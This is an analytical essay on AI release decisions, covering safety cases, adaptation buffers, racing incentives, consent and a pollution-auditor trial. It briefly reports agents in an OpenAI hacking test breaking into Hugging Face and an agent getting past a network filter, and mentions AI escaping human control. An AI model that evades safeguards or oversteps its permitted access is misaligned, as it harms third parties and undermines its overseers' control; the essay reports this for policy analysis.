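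Some harms would not involve misuse. A model that refuses to help build a bomb can still put many people out of work, or concentrate wealth in a few companies, when customers use it as the developer intended. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path* makes this point and proposes three questions about any such risk. Would highly capable AI make the harm possible in a new way or on a new scale? Would anyone benefit from causing it? Do existing institutions effectively prevent it? Answers of yes, yes and no indicate a serious problem. An economist or a labour lawyer may be better placed than an AI engineer to answer the third question. The chapter opposes building AGI soon, and its questions don't measure how bad a harm would be.

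### Thresholds and safety cases

Developers already use capability thresholds with matching safeguards as their criterion. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested more ambitious thresholds soon after OpenAI's board crisis in 2023. He told Gardels in *When To Stop AI* that systems able to choose their own questions and goals would need red lines they could not cross. He expected governments to referee the tests, which he thought would be very difficult to design.

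Outsiders with enough access to a model can check part of this by repeating the developer's tests and trying to break the safeguards. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions or tools. A threshold is also usually fixed in advance, while the danger depends on conditions outside the company. The same hacking ability is less dangerous in a country whose hospitals install patches within days than in one where they take a year.

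A safety case can take these conditions into account. It is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low, for a particular use in particular surroundings. The developer begins with an overall claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make about advanced AI:

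- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but control measures would stop it.
- It could cause one despite those measures, but its behaviour shows that it would not.
- Other AI advisers, which have earned trust, judge it to be safe.

A developer arguing that its model will not cause a long blackout might show that the model cannot break into a power grid's control systems, or that its filters catch people who ask it to. The developer might also argue that grid operators have already repaired the weaknesses such an attack would exploit. The operators would have to supply evidence of those repairs, which would make societal preparedness part of the developer's argument.

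An outside reviewer can check each step of a safety case for gaps. The greatest weakness is probably a danger nobody thought to include, or an assumption everyone shared. OpenAI wrongly believed it had isolated the agents in its July hacking test from one another. A safety case for that test would probably have relied on their isolation, and a reviewer who only read the document might have accepted that claim. Reviewers therefore need to test the system as well as the argument. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues suggest in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that developers publish their safety cases, which would at least let people outside the company point out what was missing.

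### Time for defences to catch up

Once one developer has built a model with a dangerous ability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs always fell at this rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years. One example can't establish a general rate, but it shows why restrictions on the largest developers may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

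Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It is the time between when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and when that ability is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that society should use this time to strengthen its defences. Permanently keeping a given level of ability out of everyone's hands would require more and more surveillance as the necessary computers became cheaper. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons if they needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough.

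Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can postpone its end by keeping their newest models private for a time. Researchers can bring its start forward by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. For example, they can run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

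Bernardi and colleagues describe how people could use the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or how widely it spreads. Society can intervene at three points, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. For attacks on essential services, avoidance could mean international agreements that make it easier to catch and prosecute the attackers. Defence could mean using AI to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether those responses work.

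This gives a fairly concrete test of preparedness: whether the necessary defences will be in place before the buffer ends. Evaluators can estimate how quickly cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. But developers see only part of the information that hospitals, banks, software companies and public agencies hold about their own defences. The dispute over Project Glasswing's fixes suggests that even counting repairs can be difficult.

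Toner does not claim the strategy will always work. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because humanity has no experience with machines more capable than itself.

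### Consensus before superintelligence

Most of these proposals let developers go ahead unless someone finds a sufficient danger. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* reverses this by calling for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October that the early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 71,000 people have now signed the statement.

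Surveys could show whether researchers agree, and opinion polls could measure public support. The statement does not specify how large a majority of researchers or the public is needed, or whose scientific opinion counts. Some critics object to the condition itself. In an exchange quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the policy analyst Dean Ball said he could not see how existing research could proceed under a ban that lasted until superintelligence was "proven safe". Scientists might need to study systems close to superintelligence before they could agree on how to control it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

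Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors could estimate the amount of computation from the chips a developer uses. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, so they set the limit low. It is below the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is already available.

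### What experts can settle

Each proposal combines questions that experts can investigate with a judgement about how much risk to accept.

| Criterion | What experts can investigate | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Whether the model can do a dangerous task, and how often its safeguards fail | How many failures are too many |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence supports each step of the argument | Which harms count, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
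| Adaptation buffer | How soon the ability will spread, and how long the defences will take | How much damage to tolerate in the meantime, and who should pay for the defences |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Whether scientists agree on a method of control, and how many people support going ahead | How much agreement is enough, and what society owes to those who object |

Suppose experts agree that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 10. They also agree that the model will speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives. On average, the release saves a net 40 lives. But the people who would die in the attack may not be the patients who would benefit, and they may never have agreed to the risk. Some people would also accept a worse average outcome to avoid a single large disaster. More tests of the model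 can't settle whether the risk is acceptable, and a computer scientist has no better claim to decide that than a nurse or a farmer.

Estimates of the risk from superintelligence raise the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. They call this unacceptable, because industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also quote Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. His estimate is at least as high as the one they call unacceptable, yet he runs Anthropic, which builds frontier AI. He could reply that the danger would remain if Anthropic stopped. That is partly a factual claim about his competitors, but it doesn't establish how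 much danger the public should have to accept.

Findings and judgements overlap more than the table shows. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and no experiment could have produced that number. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide they have enough evidence, because the amount they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Experts also disagree widely about the probability of disasters that have never happened. Their knowledge should still carry great weight on questions about what a system can do. A popular vote should not decide, for example, whether a model can write a working cyberattack.

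### Learning by using the technology

Society may never become ready at a single moment. Brundage's definition refers to "increasingly capable" systems, so a society could be ready for this year's models but not for next year's. A large bank might be ready while a small hospital is not. This is a good reason to avoid one verdict on AI as a whole, but companies still have to decide whether and when to release each model. Someone can ask whether the relevant defences exist for each release.

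A more serious objection is that societies learn to live with a technology by using it. In its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems so that people could experience their benefits and drawbacks, institutions could adapt, and governments could write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. If developers kept their work secret until it was finished, the public would face a much larger change all at once. Bernardi and colleagues also favour staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a system, because it gives society time to adapt and lets people monitor how early users behave.

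Society can probably learn things from gradual release that no laboratory test could show. Gradual release works best when problems appear early and on a small scale, with enough time to respond before the next release. But developers control the timing, and competition pushes them to move quickly. A weaker model may also reveal little about a stronger one. People who get bad advice from a chatbot learn to check what it tells them, but this does little to prepare them for agents that can attack a company's computers.

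Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to have much more time than this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and spreading them through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings, reorganise work and retrain staff. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and other institutions where mistakes can do serious harm adopt new systems especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades, and recommend making society more resilient rather than taking drastic measures to control AI.

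The working-hours figure is old, and use has grown since, particularly in programming. The broader argument about slow institutions is still plausible and gives good reason to doubt predictions of overnight economic change. But slow adoption can make security worse. A criminal can start using a new hacking tool the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need months to replace vulnerable equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor also think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it.

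### When nobody can undo the decision

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma behind many of these disagreements in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but people can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British inquiry into motor cars, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Full proof that society is ready would require the same foresight that people lack early on.

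Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could correct later with reasonable effort and expense. His advice supports gradual release as long as a company can withdraw a model and repair the damage, and much greater caution otherwise.

Whether it is better to release a model or wait can depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Suppose there is an 80% chance that society is ready, in which case the release brings a benefit of 10. If society is not ready, the release causes a permanent loss of 100. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12 on average. If the developer could withdraw the model in time to limit the loss to 5, going ahead would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7. Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether society was ready, but would reduce the benefit to 8. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 8, or 6.4, in both cases, which makes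 it far better than an irreversible release but slightly worse than a reversible one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in 1974, about development that permanently destroys natural environments.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence. Probably few did, but people could usually regulate, redesign or abandon those technologies after something went wrong. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) argues that creating AI more capable than humans across nearly all tasks could be irreversible, because people might permanently lose control of it. If that happened, they could not learn from the mistake and try again. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is a less speculative example of an irreversible step.

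Waiting can also cause harm, some of it irreversible. A patient may die before AI helps researchers find a cure. A delay also achieves little if nobody uses it to strengthen defences or gather evidence, or if a competitor takes the same step anyway. These objections weaken the case for stopping everything, but they don't justify treating a permanent step like a trial that a company can end at will. Developers can also misjudge whether a step is reversible. OpenAI treated its July hacking test as a contained experiment, but switching the agents off could not undo the break-in at Hugging Face.

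## Why should a developer not be the only judge?

A frontier developer usually knows more about its own model than anyone else does, so the claim that other people should share in the decision needs an argument. There are at least four, and they start from different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Unequal stakes

Suppose a release brings society a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, and p is the probability that it goes badly. On average, the release is worth (1 − p)B − pL to society, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L). If the developer receives a share b of the benefit and bears a share k of the loss, the release is worth (1 − p)bB − pkL to the developer on average, which is positive only if p is below bB/(bB + kL).

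If the benefit B is 1 and the loss L is 99, society should go ahead only if the risk is below 1%. If the developer receives 10% of the benefit and bears 0.1% of the loss, its limit is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.099), or about 50%. At a risk of 20%, the developer would gain 0.06 on average, while society as a whole would lose 19. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real shares.

The argument depends on the developer following its own interests and having a larger share of the benefit than of the loss. If the shares are equal, b and k cancel out and both limits are 1%, however small the shares are.

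A company's share of the loss could also be larger than its share of the benefit. It might earn only a small part of what its model is worth to customers, while lawsuits and bad publicity made it pay for much of the harm. With 2% of the benefit and 10% of the loss, its limit would be about 0.2%, and it would turn down releases that society should want. This may well happen with ordinary product defects. It is less likely with catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion loses the same amount whether it causes $2 trillion of damage or $100 trillion, so its share of the loss falls from 50% to 1%.

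Developers may accept more risk than bystanders even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, including them, because they have more to gain. Suppose a bystander values her life 99 times as much as anything she would get from the new model, so her limit is 1%. An executive values his life just as highly but would gain ten times as much, in money and fame, so his limit is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9%. The danger to his own life makes him much more careful than the company in the first example, but less careful than the bystander would like. An executive who cared about everyone else's losses as much as his own would use society's limit, but outsiders can't easily check whether he cares that much.

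Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing AI companies that would all lose their stakes in a catastrophe. Each still goes faster than is good for the three together, because it counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

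Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the model so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model's figures are therefore not estimates of the real danger. But its common rule leaves out everyone outside the companies. If the rule also counted the public's losses, it would probably be stricter, unless the benefits to customers outweighed those losses.

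### When any one developer can act

Even if all developers cared only about the common good, there would still be a problem, because any one of them could act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

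When any one of several people can take a step on their own that affects everyone, and each estimates the step's value with some error, the decision effectively belongs to whoever has the most favourable estimate. The more people there are, the more likely it is that this estimate is too high. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse and compare it to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

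Suppose five developers can each release a certain kind of model, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging whether the release would do more good than harm. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five correctly reject a harmful release is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one goes ahead. If a release required a majority vote of the five, the chance of a harmful one going ahead would fall to about 0.9%, because at least three developers would have to be wrong.

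| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity produces the opposite error, because the most pessimistic developer then decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution the others support. They recommend a majority vote where one is possible. Where it isn't, each person can demand stronger evidence before acting alone, raising that standard as the number of people who could act increases. Under their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", someone who complies may still think the group is wrong.

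The 41% figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. But AI developers read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. In the extreme case, they would all make the same mistakes, and a harmful release would have a 10% chance of going ahead under any of the three rules. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful. A judge who uses different methods may add more than another developer would.

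Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. This seems especially relevant to AI, since someone who considers frontier AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it, and so would have no vote.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own remedy, which is that many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this record as a reason to reject the remedy. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that earlier societies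 pressed people so hard to conform that a bias towards acting alone may have done some good. The main outside pressure on AI companies, by contrast, is to go ahead, because they are competing.

### How racing lowers caution

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the competition to develop transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each company's capability determines how quickly it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. Precautions reduce the risk of disaster but slow the company down, and the first to finish wins. A company can therefore improve its chance of winning by cutting its precautions, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The companies might all prefer a careful race, but none of them can bring one about by being careful alone.

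*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, warns that competing teams may take resources away from safety even if each team understands the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Outsiders would then be less able to notice when precautions were weakening.

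Experimental evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers predicted that participants would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

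The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one, and that those who were behind made more unsafe choices than those who were ahead. The effect of an opponent's last move was fairly consistent, but the effect of a player's position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both results need a new experiment to confirm them. The players were risking their own winnings, whereas a developer also puts other people at risk.

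### Judging your own work

A developer can also misjudge the risk because it wants to go ahead. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept weak evidence for a conclusion you want to be true and demand strong evidence for one you don't. The argument is that evidence about frontier models is often ambiguous, and the people who interpret it at a developer usually gain from a release, so their mistakes will tend to favour going ahead. In the example with a 1% limit, a sincere executive might estimate a 20% risk at 0.5% and conclude that the release was good for everyone.

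The gains are large enough to affect people's judgement. In his January essay, reported by Axios, Amodei wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and called this "the trap", because such a prize makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI at all. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single funding round. Employees often own shares, so a delay can cost both executives and safety staff money.

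William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before he resigned, thinks money is only part of the problem. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he argues that people who have worked hard on a system, including on its safety, can't be relied on to examine its dangers critically. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any decision that risks a disaster, and independent reviewers to check the developer's reasoning. He also wants a large margin for error. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides would not justify the risk, though benefits ten times as large might.

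Saunders also describes OpenAI's internal discussion of the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The draft did not say whether the company would release a model at the Critical level, and a senior executive asked whether they might sometimes want to. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release High or Critical models unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted one. Internal criticism therefore improved the policy, but many of the people who spoke up later left, and under OpenAI's departure agreements they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. Saunders points out that OpenAI could have dismissed a dissenting member of its Safety Advisory Group and then used such an agreement to keep that person quiet. OpenAI began to drop these terms after they became public.

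This testimony comes from one former employee who left because he had lost trust in the company's leaders, so it can't show how often bias has changed a decision. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026 are evidence that commercial interests don't always determine what a company does. A developer's conclusion can also be correct even when the developer benefits from it. Outsiders have interests too. A non-profit that warns about AI may attract more donations when people are frightened, and a regulator is more likely to be blamed for an accident than for a delayed cure. Replacing the developer with a single outside judge might replace one bias with another. The argument is a stronger reason to have more than one kind of institution examine the evidence.

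### Who agreed to the risk?

Even a developer with perfect judgement might lack the right to decide. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks the reader to imagine being in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström then compares the driver to Altman, who was about to release GPT-5, though the driver, unlike Altman, asked his passengers first.

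The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developing and releasing ever more powerful AI exposes almost everyone to a risk of catastrophe.
2. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without some form of consent.
3. AI companies have not obtained that consent.
4. They therefore have no right to decide on their own to go ahead.

The second premise is the difficult one. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who points out that if everyone affected by a large engineering project could refuse it, no such project would ever happen. With eight billion people, one objector in a million would mean 8,000 vetoes. But if people can't refuse, Hansson thinks it is misleading to speak of informed consent. Häggström accepts that the medical idea does not apply to AI. He asks instead for collective consent through democratic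 elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic against AI companies, recalls that Altman seemed to share this concern in 2016. He told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, though the company has no such board today. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people "get to decide what happens to me".

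A defender of the companies could reply that people constantly impose risks on others without asking, by driving a car or building a chemical plant. Waiting also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients who might have benefited from a new treatment. Häggström doesn't think every tiny risk requires permission, and has no objection to a risk of 1 in 10³⁰. It is harder to decide how large a risk must be before it does require permission. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. He thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers, which is a reasonable consideration. But another reasonable person might choose a limit a thousand times lower, and neither has any obvious right to choose for the other.

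A risk limit that seems tolerable for one model can also become intolerable when developers apply it repeatedly, and a company that considers only its own next model would miss the accumulated risk. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35).

Häggström puts the current risk well above 10%, which many experts would dispute. The consent argument does not depend on a figure that high, but it fails if the risk is negligible. It also leaves open who can consent on behalf of everyone else. People in India or Brazil, for example, would have no vote in an American election.

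### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers have good reasons to want to keep much of the decision to themselves. They can follow a model through training, test versions nobody else will see, and change a safeguard as soon as they learn it doesn't work. An outside judge would need access, time and unusual expertise to find the same problems, and would probably depend on the developer to explain the results.

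Developers can also act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in The Lord of the Rings, who takes a day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that because laws take time, companies should set common standards while legislators work. When OpenAI found in September that an agent had got past a network filter, it could stop the training run at once, whereas a government might have taken longer to act.

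The most important claim is that if a careful company stopped, its customers, staff and investors could move to a less careful one, and the world might end up with more risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. A careful company can also invent safety methods that others copy, and build AI that helps defend against careless or malicious uses. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

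He calls this strategy a "Race to the Top". When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this account, but it describes a plausible way for a company to influence rivals it has no authority over. The company might lose that influence if it left the race.

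Gan's model supports part of this case. If one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. But a successful careful company also makes its rivals go faster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can improve its rivals' behaviour somewhat without leading.

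It is also hard to tell which company is careful. Häggström recounts that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI began partly out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the existing ones, but together they added more competitors to the race.

These are strong reasons to keep developers involved and to let them stop a model without permission, but weaker reasons to let them go ahead without it. An emergency usually requires switching a system off, and few releases are so urgent that waiting for a second opinion would do serious harm. Developers can share at least some of their knowledge with a second judge. A careful company would also have less reason to fear that rivals would replace it if the same judge could stop them too. Foreign competitors are the main exception, because a national authority may have no power over them.

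### Amodei's plan and Karpf's reply

Amodei does not claim that companies like his should be the only judges. In January, after warning about authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", Axios reported. These companies control large data centres, know the most about using frontier models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He warned that a company could use its products to brainwash its customers, and concluded that the governance of AI companies deserved a lot of scrutiny.

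In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow down. He had seen AI speed up the development of its own successors, and he thought a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would give researchers time to make them much safer. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company with access close to an employee's; common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

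In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous and accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but he objects to letting the industry design its own supervision. In his view, every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

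Much of Karpf's criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf says those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay an AI company's evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them the same as its staff, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

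Karpf's point about enforcement is convincing. A company that invites people in can usually ask them to leave, and Anthropic has already withdrawn an important promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. But a rule that helps Anthropic might still be good, so its proposals need examining on their merits. Amodei's later proposals also address part of the criticism. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), on 30 November he outlined legislation that would let government block models it considered unsafe and might make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Those rules would bind Anthropic too, but no legislature has passed them, so the company is still choosing which of them to follow.

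### What a second judge would add

The four arguments are only against letting a developer go ahead on its own authority. A developer can still take part in the decision, supply most of the evidence, and refuse to release its own model. A committee of rival developers would not be enough. Its members might correct one company's optimism, but they would have similar financial interests, and the public would have no more say than before.

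A second judge could be useful even if it knew less than the developer. Suppose the developer wrongly approves 10% of harmful releases and wrongly rejects 10% of beneficial ones, while a less expert outsider misjudges 20% of each. If their mistakes are independent and both must approve a release, the share of harmful releases that go ahead falls from 10% to 2%. The share of beneficial releases that they block rises from 10% to 28%, which is a considerable drawback.

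Whether the second judge is worthwhile despite this drawback depends on how bad the harmful releases are. If the damage from a harmful release is 99 times the benefit of a good one, the second judge is worthwhile if more than about 2% of proposed releases are harmful. If the damage equals the benefit, more than 69% would have to be harmful. An outside veto therefore makes much more sense for decisions that could lead to a catastrophe than for routine chatbot updates.

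## What has happened in other industries when producers judged their own safety?

Much of the evidence from other industries is biased because it comes from inquiries into disasters, which leave out companies that judged their own products correctly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by running a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

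### A trial with pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure emissions. Plants originally chose and paid their own auditors, though an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

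The trial covered 473 plants in two cities. About half stayed under the old system, and the researchers and the regulator changed four things for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
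- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Many auditors seem to have written down a number just below the limit, which would satisfy the law without looking suspiciously good.

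| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the drop depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most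 extreme readings. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports might have changed little without a regulator willing to impose such penalties.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system.

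In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment by software and a fixed fee across the state. It is less clear how well the reform has lasted. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 audit, examined 26 reports filed under the scheme between 2017 and 2019. Some of their data did not match the regulator's inspections, and none of the reports were public. The state had also abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts. The sample was small and included power stations and refineries unlike the plants in the trial, so it doesn't show that auditors went back to inventing numbers. India's 2025 national rules forbid auditors from having financial ties to the companies they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that companies can still hire their own auditors, and that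 the rules don't address the conflict of interest this creates.

### Credit ratings and the freedom to go elsewhere

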